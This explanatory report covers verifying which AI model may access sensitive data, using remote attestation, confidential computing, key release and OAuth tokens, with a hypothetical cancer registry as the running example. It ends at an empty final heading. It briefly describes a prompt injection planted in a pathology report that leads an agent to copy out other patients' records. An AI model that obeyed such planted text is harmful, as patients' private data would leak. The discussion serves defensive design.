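# Controlling Which AI Systems May Access Data and Systems by Verifying Their Software

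## What does it mean to grant access according to which AI is asking?

Access control is the set of rules and mechanisms that determine who or what may read data or operate a system. Examples include a password prompt and a hospital's rule that only oncologists may open oncology files. Requests for access used to come from people and ordinary programs, but now they also come from AI agents. An agent is a model combined with instructions, tools and credentials so that it can take actions, and it may query a database or start a payment without a person approving each step. A data holder may want to admit one agent and refuse another because it has tested the first and knows nothing about the second.

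A hypothetical cancer registry holds pathology reports on several hundred thousand patients and wants to extract the tumour stage from each report, which is slow work for human coders. It tested version 3 of a language model, which got the stages right and kept patients' names out of its output. The registry has no computers that can run the model, so an outside company runs it on its own machines. The registry allows only version 3 to read the records. This rule is an allowlist, a list of the only software admitted, with one entry. The registry is the relying party, the one that must decide whether to let an AI system in.

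The registry only receives requests from the company over a network, and these don't show whether version 3 produced them. The requests would look the same if the company had moved to version 4 last week because it is better at most things, substituted a smaller model that costs a tenth as much to run, or made an honest mistake when setting up a server.

### Claim, check and permission

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names identification, authentication and authorization as the principles to carry over to agents.

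Identification is the claim to be a particular AI system. A request may reach the registry labelled "version 3", but anybody can write that label. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) note in *IDs for AI Systems* that even where a program's request includes the AI system's name, an attacker can mimic it. Asking the model for its name only produces another unverified claim. In the fictional break-in that opens *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), one of the agents involved identifies itself as a particular numbered build of Claude, and nobody will admit to having run it.

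Authentication checks the applicant's claim of identity, and authorization determines what the applicant may then do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates the two because an agent can hold a valid credential and still lack the authority for a specific request. Suppose version 3 has been authenticated beyond doubt and requests patients' home addresses. The system should refuse, because staging a tumour doesn't require an address. Even carefully chosen permissions offer little protection if any program can pass as version 3.

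Many organisations barely authenticate their agents. They give an agent an API key, a secret string that it sends with each request to another program. *Back to the Future*, a NIST post from August 2026, warns that such a key does not prove identity, since any person or service that has it can use it. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% use shared API keys for them. If the registry worked this way, any person or program with the key could read the records.

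### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. One common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Version 3 consists mostly of its model weights, the numbers learned in training that, with the model's architecture, determine how it computes its outputs. The registry hashes the weights file it tested, which might be several hundred gigabytes, and keeps the 64-character result. If somebody changes one weight in the fourth decimal place, the file's hash becomes an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same hash.

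A matching hash shows that two files are identical, but it doesn't show which file the company's computer is running. The hash isn't secret, so a company running version 4 can send the hash of version 3 as easily as it can claim to be running version 3.

A digital signature shows that a message came from someone who holds a particular key. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. Software computes the signature from the message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if the message has changed. To test whether the company's agent currently holds the private key, the registry can send it a random number that has never been used before and require a signature on that number. An eavesdropper can't reuse a recorded reply because the number is different each time. An API key doesn't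 protect against such reuse because the secret itself is sent with every request.

The registry still has to know whose key it is dealing with. A certificate is a signed statement from an issuer that a given public key belongs to a given name. Browsers use certificates to confirm that a website belongs to the domain in the address bar, but this is no evidence that the business behind the website is honest. In the same way, a certificate in the operating company's name lets the registry confirm that it is dealing with that company, but not which model the company has loaded. A certificate can cover the model only if the issuer had a way to find out which one was loaded. The leading candidate is remote attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of what the computer has loaded.

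### Four things that "which AI" can mean

An AI system in use has several identities at once, so "version 3" is less exact than it sounds. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four, arguing that people who confuse them choose the wrong remedy. Here is how the four apply to the registry.

| Kind of identity | In the registry's case | Typical evidence | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights and architecture of version 3 | Hash of the weights; a model card describing training and tests | Until retraining |
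| Agent | Version 3 with its instructions to extract stages, and its tools | Hash of the instructions; an agent card listing its skills | A session or task |
| Workload | The particular process now running on one of the company's servers | A short-lived certificate or token | Very short |
| Delegated | Permission from the registry's epidemiologist to read lung cancer reports | An access token, a signed credential that states what its holder may do | As long as the grant |

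The model behind an agent can change while the agent keeps running. Many agents are small programs that send text to a model elsewhere on the network, so the company can switch the program to version 4 of the model without changing the instructions, the server or the access token. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, also changes the model and is easier to overlook. Chan and colleagues would give a fine-tuned system a new identifier, linked to the old one, because the extra training can change how it behaves.

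An agent can change while its weights stay the same. The company might give it an email tool, or rewrite its instructions so that it summarises whole reports instead of returning only a stage. The hash of the weights would still match, but the agent could now send the records it reads somewhere else. Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related weaknesses at this level, where an attacker can plant instructions, steal credentials or misuse a tool without touching the model.

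A change of workload is usually harmless. The company might restart the agent on another server after one fails, or run five hundred copies to clear a backlog, all with the same weights, instructions and permission. The change may still matter to the registry, because the new server could be in another country or have an administrator who can read its memory. SPIFFE is a framework for giving workloads, or running programs, cryptographic identities, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes its credentials as valid for minutes.

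Finally, authority can lapse without any change in the software. The epidemiologist's project ends on Friday, and on Monday the same process, with the same weights and instructions, is no longer allowed to read anything. Any model, agent or workload can carry a grant of this sort, so Otsuka and colleagues do not treat it as fully equal to the other three. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly distinguishes identity binding, which establishes who acts on whose behalf, from delegation, which limits how much authority is passed along.

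Some designs check several of these together. In *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), each operation carries a token from the person who started the work, the agent service's identity, and the context of the task. An agent working for the epidemiologist may then read only the records that the epidemiologist's permissions, the agent's role, and the current task all allow, so it can never exceed the epidemiologist's permissions.

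However, none of those three terms is a fingerprint of the model, so replacing version 3 with version 4 leaves the intersection unchanged. The omission probably reflects the purpose of most of this work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that recent research has converged on delegated authority as the central element of agent identity, which makes sense if the aim is to hold somebody accountable. The registry's rule instead depends on what the agent consists of. Some designs include this information. Otsuka and colleagues describe one that puts a hash of the model's parameters into the agent's identity document, so that any modification of the model invalidates the identity.

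Standards bodies have not settled this either. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and whether it should be tied to specific hardware, software or organisational boundaries. Their first project would focus on agents inside an enterprise and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. The registry's agent fits neither group neatly, because it works under contract but runs on machines the registry does not control.

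### Rules about software and rules about people

Much of AI policy concerns who may use AI. For example, a developer may offer its strongest model only to security researchers it has vetted, or a law may require a cloud company to check who its customers are. The registry instead controls which AI software may access its patient records.

The two kinds of rule can give opposite results for the same request. An oncologist with every possible clearance fails the registry's test if they send version 4 to fetch the records, while a stranger running an unmodified copy of version 3 passes. To keep the stranger out, the registry also needs a rule about people or organisations.

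Arbel and colleagues draw a related distinction for liability law, between thin and thick identity. Thin identity ties each action of an AI to a responsible human, much as know-your-customer rules tie bank transactions to identifiable people. Thick identity picks out the AI agents themselves, as lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalize them directly. They think thick identity is much harder to establish, because AIs can copy, split and merge. The registry's rule requires neither kind. Under that rule, five hundred copies of version 3 can all have access if each runs the approved file, and no one has to decide how many agents they are.

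The identification of agents came up repeatedly at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026), written after that meeting, asks why anyone wants to identify them in the first place. The registry has a narrow reason, which is that it tested one piece of software and its evidence does not extend to any other.

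### How an AI's ID can mislead

Suppose the developer of version 3 issues an ID for it. Chan and colleagues propose that an ID contain an identifier, which is a unique string, and attributes, which can be any information useful to anyone dealing with the system, such as test results, past incidents, or the name of the company running it. They compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which an inspector can use to look up that aircraft's maintenance history. They would issue IDs to instances, roughly individual chat sessions, because two sessions of the same system can behave differently once users have given them different instructions or an attacker has hijacked one.

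They list three ways the recipient of such an ID can be deceived. The first is tampering. The company's system sends a correct ID for version 4, and someone on the network changes the 4 to a 3. Encrypting the connection with TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, protects against this. The second is ID spoofing, in which an attacker writes a false ID and passes it off as the developer's. The developer can defend against this by signing its IDs and having a trusted third party confirm that the public key belongs to the developer.

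Instance spoofing is the serious threat for the registry. The developer did issue the ID and the signature is valid, but the company attaches it to requests from a cheaper model. Chan and colleagues suggest binding the ID cryptographically to the system's outputs, and point to C2PA, a standard for attaching verifiable statements of origin to content. Binding helps against outsiders but much less against the company itself, because the company runs the software that would do it. A signature made with the company's own key shows only that the company stands by the statement. The registry needs evidence from a component in the company's machine whose reports the company cannot falsify.

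Even an ID that survives all three attacks may be wrong, because the receiving party has to trust its author, who can make mistakes. Chan and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which, as of April 2024, had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, its public description of the system. They proposed only limited experiments and wanted services to remain open to AI systems without IDs, perhaps at a slower rate. The registry's rule is much stricter. It gives no records to a system without proof, so it relies much more on the proof.

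Whether that is wise depends on whether version 3 is in fact what will read the records when the evidence indicates it is, and on whether a valid proof achieves the rule's purpose. The registry chose version 3 to get accurate tumour stages and keep patients' details private. But a pathology report might contain a prompt injection, which is text placed in material an AI reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Those instructions might be to copy out every other report in the batch. Otsuka and colleagues observe that in this kind of hijack, the token's signature is correct, the hash of the model matches, and every cryptographic check passes.

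## How can a distant computer prove what software it is running?

In remote attestation, the processor in the company's machine provides the registry's evidence. As the machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next piece before running it, and the processor adds each hash to a running record that no program can overwrite. When the registry asks what the machine has loaded, the processor signs the record with a key that its manufacturer has certified. The registry then compares the record with the one that approved software would produce.

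### How the record builds up

A company that alters a program can also alter the program's report of its own hash, so measurement has to start with something the company cannot change, such as code that the manufacturer fixed in read-only memory. This starting point is called the root of trust. Nothing on the machine measures it, so anyone who relies on it has to trust the manufacturer.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference document on the subject, gives the example of a machine with three layers. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, before running it. The bootloader then hashes the kernel, the core of the operating system, before running that. A tampered bootloader could report a false hash for the kernel, but its own hash would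 already have been recorded. A hash recorded this way as software loads is called a measurement.

The processor keeps the record in a register, a small piece of storage of fixed size. Software can ask the processor to add a measurement but cannot write a value of its own choosing. The update rule is

new = H(old || measurement)

where H is the hash function and || means joining two strings end to end. The register starts at zero when the machine or virtual machine starts. After three components it holds H(H(H(0 || m₁) || m₂) || m₃), so a single short value depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded.

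A reader can check a simplified version on a calculator. Each measurement is a three-digit number, and H joins two of them into a six-digit number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. Suppose the company changes one file, the kernel, and the kernel's measurement goes from 530 to 119.

| Component, in loading order | Measurement | Register with approved kernel | Register with altered kernel |
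|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Bootloader | 077 | 316 | 316 |
| Kernel | 530 (altered: 119) | 481 | 070 |
| Program that runs the model | 268 | 714 | 478 |

The other three files are the same in both runs, but the register ends at 478 instead of 714. Swapping the order of the approved kernel and model program also changes the final value, to 190.

The toy example is easy to cheat because the altered kernel, once running, could feed in 504 instead of the model program's true measurement and return the register to 714. The real systems use SHA-384, whose output is 384 bits long, so an attacker would have to make about 2³⁸⁴ guesses to return the register to the approved value.

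The final value doesn't show which component changed, so machines usually also send a log of the individual measurements. Anyone can replay the log through the update rule, and if the result equals the signed register value, the log is accurate. The company can carry the log over its own network, because any edit would make the result differ from the signed value.

### From challenge to verdict

The company could copy the number 714 from a machine that actually runs the approved software. To prevent this, whoever is checking sends the machine a fresh random number, called a nonce. The processor then produces a quote, which is a message containing the nonce and the register values, signed with a private key that stays inside the hardware.

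The checker follows the certificates from the processor's key up to the manufacturer's root key, which it already has. It verifies the signature, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with its reference values, the measurements that approved software should produce. An old quote replayed by the company will contain the wrong nonce, and if the company signs a false statement with its own key, no certificate will link that key to the manufacturer.

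The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the measurements may be much older. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a machine may generate values when it starts and sign them long afterwards. A quote signed at noon can describe what a server loaded three weeks ago. If an attacker took over the running kernel at eleven without loading anything new, the registers would not change. Timestamps are an alternative to nonces, but many trusted execution environments have no reliable clock.

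Some operators repeat the challenge to catch machines that have restarted with different software since the last one. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that rents computing power from anonymous hardware owners. Each machine has to answer a new nonce about every 72 minutes. This still misses an attacker who changes only what is in memory.

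### Who does what

Birkholz and colleagues assign the work to separate roles, and most of the field has taken up their terms.

| Role | Job | In the registry's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The company's server |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester's hardware produces genuine evidence | The makers of the processor and the GPU |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to compare against | Whoever builds the approved software |
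| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a signed result | A service that the registry trusts |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The registry |

One organisation can fill several roles, so the registry could be its own verifier, but it would then have to keep up with every manufacturer's formats, certificates and security notices. A separate verifier can do that work and issue results in one standard form, which the registry can check with only the verifier's public key. However, a compromised verifier can approve anything. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a cautious relying party make the verifier attest to its own software first.

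The evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the passport model, the company's server sends its evidence to the verifier and receives a signed result, which it can show to the registry and anyone else who asks. In the background-check model, the server gives its evidence to the registry, which forwards it to the verifier. The passport model saves work when one server deals with many data holders. The background-check model suits a registry that wants a current answer for a specific request.

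One of the architecture's opening examples is a health system that refuses to send electronic records to a machine in an unknown state. But Birkholz and colleagues warn against treating an endorsement as permission. A firm may want only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer. Likewise, the registry can't tell whose machine it is dealing with from even a perfect quote.

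### Intel TDX: from report to quote

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that the computer's operator cannot read or alter what runs there. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) isolate a whole virtual machine in this way, called a confidential virtual machine. The hypervisor, the operator's software for running virtual machines, still starts the virtual machine and gives it processor time, but can read its memory only in encrypted form. *PAL\*M* (2026) notes that a hypervisor under the adversary's control creates these virtual machines, so a new one should not be trusted until it has proved, through attestation, what software it is running.

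The TDX module, which is software that Intel signs and the processor runs in a protected mode, does the measuring. As the hypervisor loads the virtual machine's first pages of memory, the module hashes them into a static register. Code inside the virtual machine then adds later components, such as the kernel, to four runtime registers using the update rule above. Each register holds 48 bytes. The quote includes these measurements and the processor's measurement of the TDX module itself.

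Intel's 2020 white paper on TDX sets out how a quote comes about:

1. The challenge reaches the software inside the virtual machine, which asks the TDX module for a report. It can hand over 64 bytes of its own choosing, such as the nonce.
2. The module calls a special processor instruction. The processor assembles a report from the 64 bytes, the measurements and the version numbers of Intel's security components.
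3. The processor attaches a message authentication code (MAC), which is a checksum computed with a secret key.
4. The virtual machine passes the report, by way of the hypervisor, to the quoting enclave, a small Intel program that runs in its own TEE on the same machine.
5. The quoting enclave has the processor check the MAC and, if it is right, signs the report. The signed report is the quote.

The report has to be converted into a quote because checking its MAC requires the same secret key that made it, and that key never leaves the processor. Only a program on the same machine can therefore verify the report. Anyone with the public key can check the signature on the quote, and Intel's *Trust Domain at Runtime* guide says they can do so anywhere.

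The quote passes through the hypervisor, which the company controls, and the quoting enclave may run on the company's operating system. If the design holds, the company still cannot forge anything. It can refuse to deliver quotes, but then the registry sends no records.

The quoting enclave creates its own signing key, so a chain of certificates has to link that key to Intel. A second Intel enclave on the machine signs a certificate for it, using a key specific to that processor and its current level of security updates. Intel certifies the processor's key. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* guide, the owner must register each machine with Intel when it first starts and again after adding or swapping a processor. Intel's registration service uses data from the machine to check that its processors are genuine, then issues the certificate for the processor's key. *Proof of Cloud* (2025)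 describes the root of trust in TDX as established through interaction with Intel.

A verifier that compares only hashes can still approve an unsafe machine. For instance, if the debug flag in the quote is on, the host can read the virtual machine's private memory even if every measurement is correct. The quote also contains the version numbers of the security components. To judge them, the verifier needs current lists from Intel, which expire 30 days after download. When a machine installs Intel's fix for a flaw, it gets a new attestation key, which lets a verifier tell patched machines from unpatched ones.

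### The GPU's own report

A large model does most of its computing on graphics processors, or GPUs, and TDX protects only the CPU and its memory. The GPU must hold the model and the patient's text unencrypted in its memory while it works on them. NVIDIA added a confidential mode to its GPUs with the H100, but has published few details of how the mode works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of its design by instrumenting NVIDIA's open-source drivers and intercepting the traffic between the drivers and the chip.

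NVIDIA burns a secret key into each GPU's fuses during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it combines that secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, so different firmware leads to a different key. A verifier program inside the confidential virtual machine collects a chain of five certificates linking the attestation key to NVIDIA's root. It replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy, in case the driver is compromised. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.

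The verifier then requests the report, which contains 64 measurement records covering such things as firmware and configuration. It reads the reported driver and firmware versions, downloads NVIDIA's signed reference files for those versions, and compares each record with the permitted values. *EnclaveX* (2026) says that, for the H100's generation, passing these checks establishes that the chip is a genuine NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode. Identifying the model that the GPU is running requires a separate measurement of the weights.

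### Binding the two chips together

A valid quote from a CPU and a valid report from a GPU don't show that the two chips are working together. The company could take the report from a confidential GPU in one rack and process the records on an ordinary GPU in another.

Part of the answer is to encrypt traffic between the confidential virtual machine and the GPU. During start-up, the GPU and the NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine agree on a shared secret, from which they derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic. Gu and colleagues counted 32 keys just for the H100's copy engines, which move data in and out of GPU memory. The virtual machine encrypts a patient's report before it leaves protected memory, and the GPU decrypts it on arrival, so someone tapping the connection gets ciphertext. But Gu and colleagues found some leaks, such as unencrypted metadata about the commands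 the driver sends.

The registry cannot observe this channel, so it relies on the software in the virtual machine to set the channel up, check the GPU's report and stop if the check fails. On the H100, Gu and colleagues found that the chips agree on keys during start-up, and that the user can switch the GPU to its ready state once attestation has succeeded. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a stricter order on a newer system, in which the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain has passed. If software controls whether to proceed, the CPU must have measured that software.

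The GPU's evidence must also be bound to the CPU's. In Patidar and colleagues' design, the virtual machine collects the GPU's signed report and puts it in the user data field of the TDX quote, so that the CPU's signature covers both. The CPU doesn't check the contents of that field, so its signature shows only that the measured software supplied this GPU report. The registry must therefore confirm from the software's hash that it is a program that reports on the GPU it actually uses.

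Intel (2026) offers a commercial verifier that accepts both kinds of evidence in one request, covering up to eight GPUs. It checks the TDX quote, sends the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's verification service, and returns one signed token with both results. Intel says that attesting the GPU alone is incomplete, because trust in the GPU depends on the confidential virtual machine that manages it. Using this verifier also makes the registry dependent on both companies' servers. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel's service issues no token unless the customer has installed a local verifier, which still needs NVIDIA's reference files.

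Two results in one token may describe different machines. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, includes an optional field for whether all the components are provably bound to each other. The field can be "true", "false" or "unknown". Under the draft's rule, a relying party releases secrets only if every component is trusted and bound to the rest.

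The draft assumes that the hardware stays the same after start-up, so the operator must be unable to plug in another GPU later. It also assumes that GPUs do not pass confidential data directly to one another. This second assumption does not suit the registry if the weights of version 3 take up several hundred gigabytes, because they will not fit on one of the 80-gigabyte GPUs that Gu and colleagues tested, and GPUs that share a model normally exchange data all the time. The newer system in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* encrypts the links between GPUs, a feature the draft does not cover.

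### How AMD's version differs

AMD's counterpart to TDX is SEV-SNP. Like TDX, it protects whole virtual machines and works with NVIDIA's GPUs. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes a design with fewer steps than TDX. A small separate processor on the CPU chip takes the measurements and signs the report itself, so no enclave has to convert a local report into a quote.

This processor hashes the virtual machine's starting memory page by page. Each step combines the previous result with a hash of the page's contents and the page's address, type and access permissions, so the same code at a different address gives a different final value. The processor derives its signing key from secrets in the chip's fuses and the firmware versions. AMD's root key certifies a key for the processor family, which in turn certifies the signing key.

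AMD's launch measurement does not cover files on disk or code that the virtual machine downloads later, so the measured kernel has to check those itself, for example against a known hash of the disk. AMD also lets the virtual machine's owner supply a signed copy of the expected measurement beforehand. If the actual measurement is different, the launch fails. Without that option, a modified image would run until a verifier noticed the mismatch.

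### Tying the proof to the connection

Suppose the company runs version 3 on one server and forwards every challenge there. The quotes are all genuine, but the company sends the patient records to another server, which runs version 4. To rule this out, the registry needs to know that the software identified in the quote is the software at the other end of its connection.

The virtual machine can solve most of this problem with the 64 bytes it may add to its report. After starting, the software inside the virtual machine generates a new TLS key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory. It hashes the public key with the registry's nonce and places the hash in the 64 bytes, and the processor signs the result. When the registry opens a TLS connection, the other side must prove that it holds the private key. The registry also hashes the public key and nonce and compares this hash with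 the one in the quote.

If they match, whatever is at the other end of the connection holds a key that the attested software created. A server running version 4 doesn't have the private key, so it cannot complete the connection. The company's network equipment can't read the records in transit because it handles only ciphertext.

The registry also has to be sure that the approved software doesn't reveal the private key. The hash only identifies the software, so somebody must have read the code to check this. Ordinary cloud practice can also get in the way, because many services let a separate machine at the edge of the data centre handle TLS and forward the traffic inside unencrypted. If the company did that, the records would be readable before they reached the virtual machine, and the comparison of keys would correctly fail.

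Two parties can use an existing protocol, TLS, for this exchange. Birkholz and colleagues describe placing the evidence in an extension of the certificate that the server already presents when a TLS connection opens. Asad and colleagues point out that the 64 bytes can commit the software to much more than a key. The software can list its nonce, key and other claims in a document of any length and put the document's hash in the field.

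### Twenty years of trusted computing

The basic method is older than confidential virtual machines. Around 2000, an alliance of computer companies began to specify the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip for ordinary PCs. A TPM has registers with the same update rule and a key for signing their contents. Some other component must supply the measurements, as Birkholz and colleagues note, because the TPM does not inspect the computer itself.

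*Attestation-based Policy Enforcement for Remote Access* (Sailer, Jaeger and colleagues, 2004) used the TPM for a problem much like the registry's. A company could check the identity of employees who connected to its internal network from distant computers, but not whether malicious software on those computers was downloading its data at the same time. In the paper's Linux prototype, the employee's computer measured the software it loaded, and its TPM signed the measurements. The company's access system used them to decide whether to let the computer in.

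A TPM attestation of that period covered the whole machine, including the owner's operating system and everything else the owner had loaded, so the list of measurements was long and changed with each update. The owner could also read anything in memory. TDX and SEV-SNP measure only the virtual machine and lock the machine's operator out of it. This makes the list shorter, and a correct measurement now comes with some protection for the data.

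The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, now maintains the TPM's specifications. Its *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) argues that cloud customers no longer trust an operator's claims about its hardware, and that data must stay protected as it moves from the CPU to the accelerators that run AI models. It also warns that false alarms are costly, because AI supercomputers have almost no spare capacity and one wrong attestation result can lead an operator to reject hardware worth millions.

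### Timing as a substitute for special hardware

In 2004 most computers had no TPM, and small devices such as sensors had no room for one. Seshadri, Perrig and colleagues (2004) proposed SWATT, a method for such devices that times the device's response instead of relying on a secret key.

The verifier has a copy of what the device's memory should contain. It sends the device a random challenge, which a small program on the device uses to choose memory addresses in an unpredictable order. The program reads each address and uses the contents to update a checksum. The verifier computes the same checksum from its own copy and times the device's reply. An attacker who has altered part of the memory can still produce the right checksum by storing the original contents elsewhere and redirecting reads of the altered part to them, but testing each read to see whether to redirect it takes extra time.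 If a normal read takes 20 clock cycles and the test adds 2, a ten-second job takes eleven seconds, and the verifier rejects the device.

Seshadri, Luk and colleagues (2005) extended the idea to PC processors with Pioneer. Its checksum program also checksums its own code, and the researchers designed it so that, as far as they knew, nobody could make it run faster. Once the reply has passed the verifier's check, the program hashes the software the verifier wants to check and starts it immediately, so an attacker has no chance to swap it.

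The verifier has to know the exact processor and its clock speed, because a slightly faster chip would hide the extra cycles that cheating takes. The checksum program has to be as fast as possible, or an attacker could find a shortcut and use the time saved to cheat. Network delays have to be small compared with the slowdown from cheating. The device must also get no help from another computer.

A server in a distant data centre cannot meet these conditions, though a sensor on an engineer's bench can. Network delay is the smallest difficulty, because a longer checksum computation widens the gap in response time between a machine running the approved software and one faking the result. But the company chooses its own hardware and could install a faster processor than it declared. It could also pass the challenge to a neighbouring machine that has a clean copy of the approved software and can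 compute the checksum at full speed. The registry would then receive the right answer on time while version 4 read the records. The checksum contains no secret specific to one chip, so a correct reply shows only that some fast enough machine has the approved software.

Researchers have since tried moving the timer closer to the device being checked. Gu and colleagues cite SAGE, a 2023 system for GPUs without a confidential mode, in which the verifier runs in an Intel enclave on the same machine as the GPU. This cuts the distance to a few centimetres, but a remote data holder then has to trust the enclave, and for that it needs an attestation quote signed with a key from Intel's hardware.

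## How does the proof become permission?

Once the registry has checked a quote, it needs a way to give the records only to the software the quote identifies. It can encrypt the records and release the key only to attested software. Or it can keep the records on its own server and issue approved software a short-lived access token, which the server checks at every request.

### Releasing a key

Suppose the registry encrypts its pathology reports and sends them to the company. The company can store and copy the files, but it can't read them without the key. A keyserver at the registry holds the key and sends it only to software whose quote has passed the checks, an arrangement called attestation-gated key release.

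The keyserver encrypts this key before sending it, using a public key whose hash is in the quote, as for a TLS connection. The matching private key never leaves the confidential virtual machine, so the company can't decrypt the message on the way.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, applies this to three parties who don't want to rely on one another. The model's owner wants to hide the weights, the data owner wants to hide the inputs and outputs, and the service provider wants to assure both owners that it can't see any of this. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data were too slow for large models, so the model has to work on decrypted data somewhere. The white paper gives two ways to confine decryption to a TEE. A key management service can refuse any request for a key without a valid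 attestation, or the TEE can generate the keys itself.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat it as optional for the data owner to verify the software and trace what it does with the data. A data owner who skips this has to trust the model's owner. The registry has to do both, because its rule is about the software.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* sketches how the company might serve Claude this way. Most of the server's code stays outside the protected part, so engineers can change it often without putting the data at risk. A small program called the loader does the sensitive work:

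1. The loader starts in its own virtual machine. A TPM measures each stage of the start-up and reports the resulting hash.
2. A keyserver checks that the loader is running reviewed code with debugging switched off, and then releases the decryption keys.
3. A user's request reaches Anthropic already encrypted. An API server decrypts it, prepares the text for the model, encrypts it again and passes it on.
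4. The loader decrypts the request, sends it to the accelerator that runs the model, and encrypts the answer before returning it.

The loader runs only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which ensures that several engineers have reviewed the code. The request is also readable on the API server in step 3, so this server needs the same protection, which the sketch does not cover.

Anthropic calls this early research. The features for sharing encrypted memory between a host and an accelerator were not well established, so Anthropic would rely on its cloud providers to secure the data centre and the hypervisor. This is a serious gap for the registry, which doesn't want to rely on the company in that role. Anthropic also notes that the keyserver ultimately determines which environment to trust, and it is exploring designs in which other parties run their own keyservers. If the registry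 ran one, Anthropic could not approve a new loader for the registry's records by itself.

NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a design that requires less trust in the operator. The model's provider supplies an encrypted virtual machine image and encrypted weights. The operator launches the image on approved hardware and assigns it a GPU. The virtual machine then sends its attestation evidence to a key-release service, which checks it against a policy and, if it passes, sends back the model's key. The operator can still shut the service down, but it never holds the weights or the users' text in readable form. NVIDIA requires every component that can access readable data to be inside the attested boundary, including those that handle only intermediate results or details of the request.

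NVIDIA's key protects the developer's weights, and the registry would need a second key for its records. Both keys would go to the same virtual machine. The developer would release its key after checking that the software doesn't leak weights, and the registry would release its own after checking that the software is version 3 and doesn't leak records. Either could stop the work by withholding its key.

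A released key can't be recalled. If the registry encrypts 300,000 reports with one key, releases it, and discovers a flaw in the approved software the next day, every report is already exposed. With a separate key for each batch of 1,000, it could withhold the keys for the batches the software has not yet reached.

### Exchanging an identity for a token

When the registry keeps the records on its own server, the agent has to request them, and the server has to identify the agent. Many companies already identify ordinary programs with SPIFFE, whose certificates give each program a name like a web address, such as spiffe://company.example/stage-extractor. The SPIRE software implements SPIFFE and works out which program should get which name.

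A SPIRE server holds a list of names and the properties a program must have to receive each one. A helper program runs on every machine and first proves to the server which machine it is on. When a process requests an identity, the helper uses the operating system to check which account started the process and which file or container image it came from. If these match an entry on the list, the process receives a short-lived certificate.

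Engineers call this step workload attestation, but it can be much weaker than a hardware quote because the facts about the process come from an operating system that the company administers. If the company also runs the SPIRE server, the certificate amounts to the company's own statement about its software. The registry should therefore also require a verifier's result based on a hardware quote.

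The agent next exchanges this evidence for an access token. OAuth 2.0 is the standard that many websites use to let one program act on a user's account without the user's password. In the registry's case the exchange goes like this:

1. The agent sends its certificate, the verifier's result and a description of the records it wants to the registry's authorization server.
2. The authorization server applies the registry's policy. If the policy allows the request, the server signs a token stating who may use it, at which service, for which records and until when.
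3. The agent sends the token to the records service with each request. The service checks the signature, the expiry time and the permitted records, and returns only what the token covers.

Anyone who steals an ordinary token can use it until it expires. To prevent this, NIST recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, in which the token names a public key and the agent must sign each request with the matching private key. If the private key never leaves the confidential virtual machine, a stolen token is useless outside it. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on keeping such tokens from attackers.

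Older OAuth tokens describe permissions in broad terms, such as "read reports". NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension that lets an agent request access as specific as one batch of lung cancer reports. Many agents reach outside data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for models to discover and use tools. As Booth and colleagues explain, MCP relies on OAuth for authorization, so the registry could offer its records as an MCP tool and keep the same token checks.

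Tokens give the registry finer control than keys do, because the registry sees each request, can log it, and can stop answering at any moment. But the records service sends readable reports to whatever is at the other end of the connection, so the token has to be tied to an attested machine. The registry could also combine the two methods by requiring a token to download an encrypted batch and a fresh quote to obtain the key to decrypt it.

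### A policy for the registry

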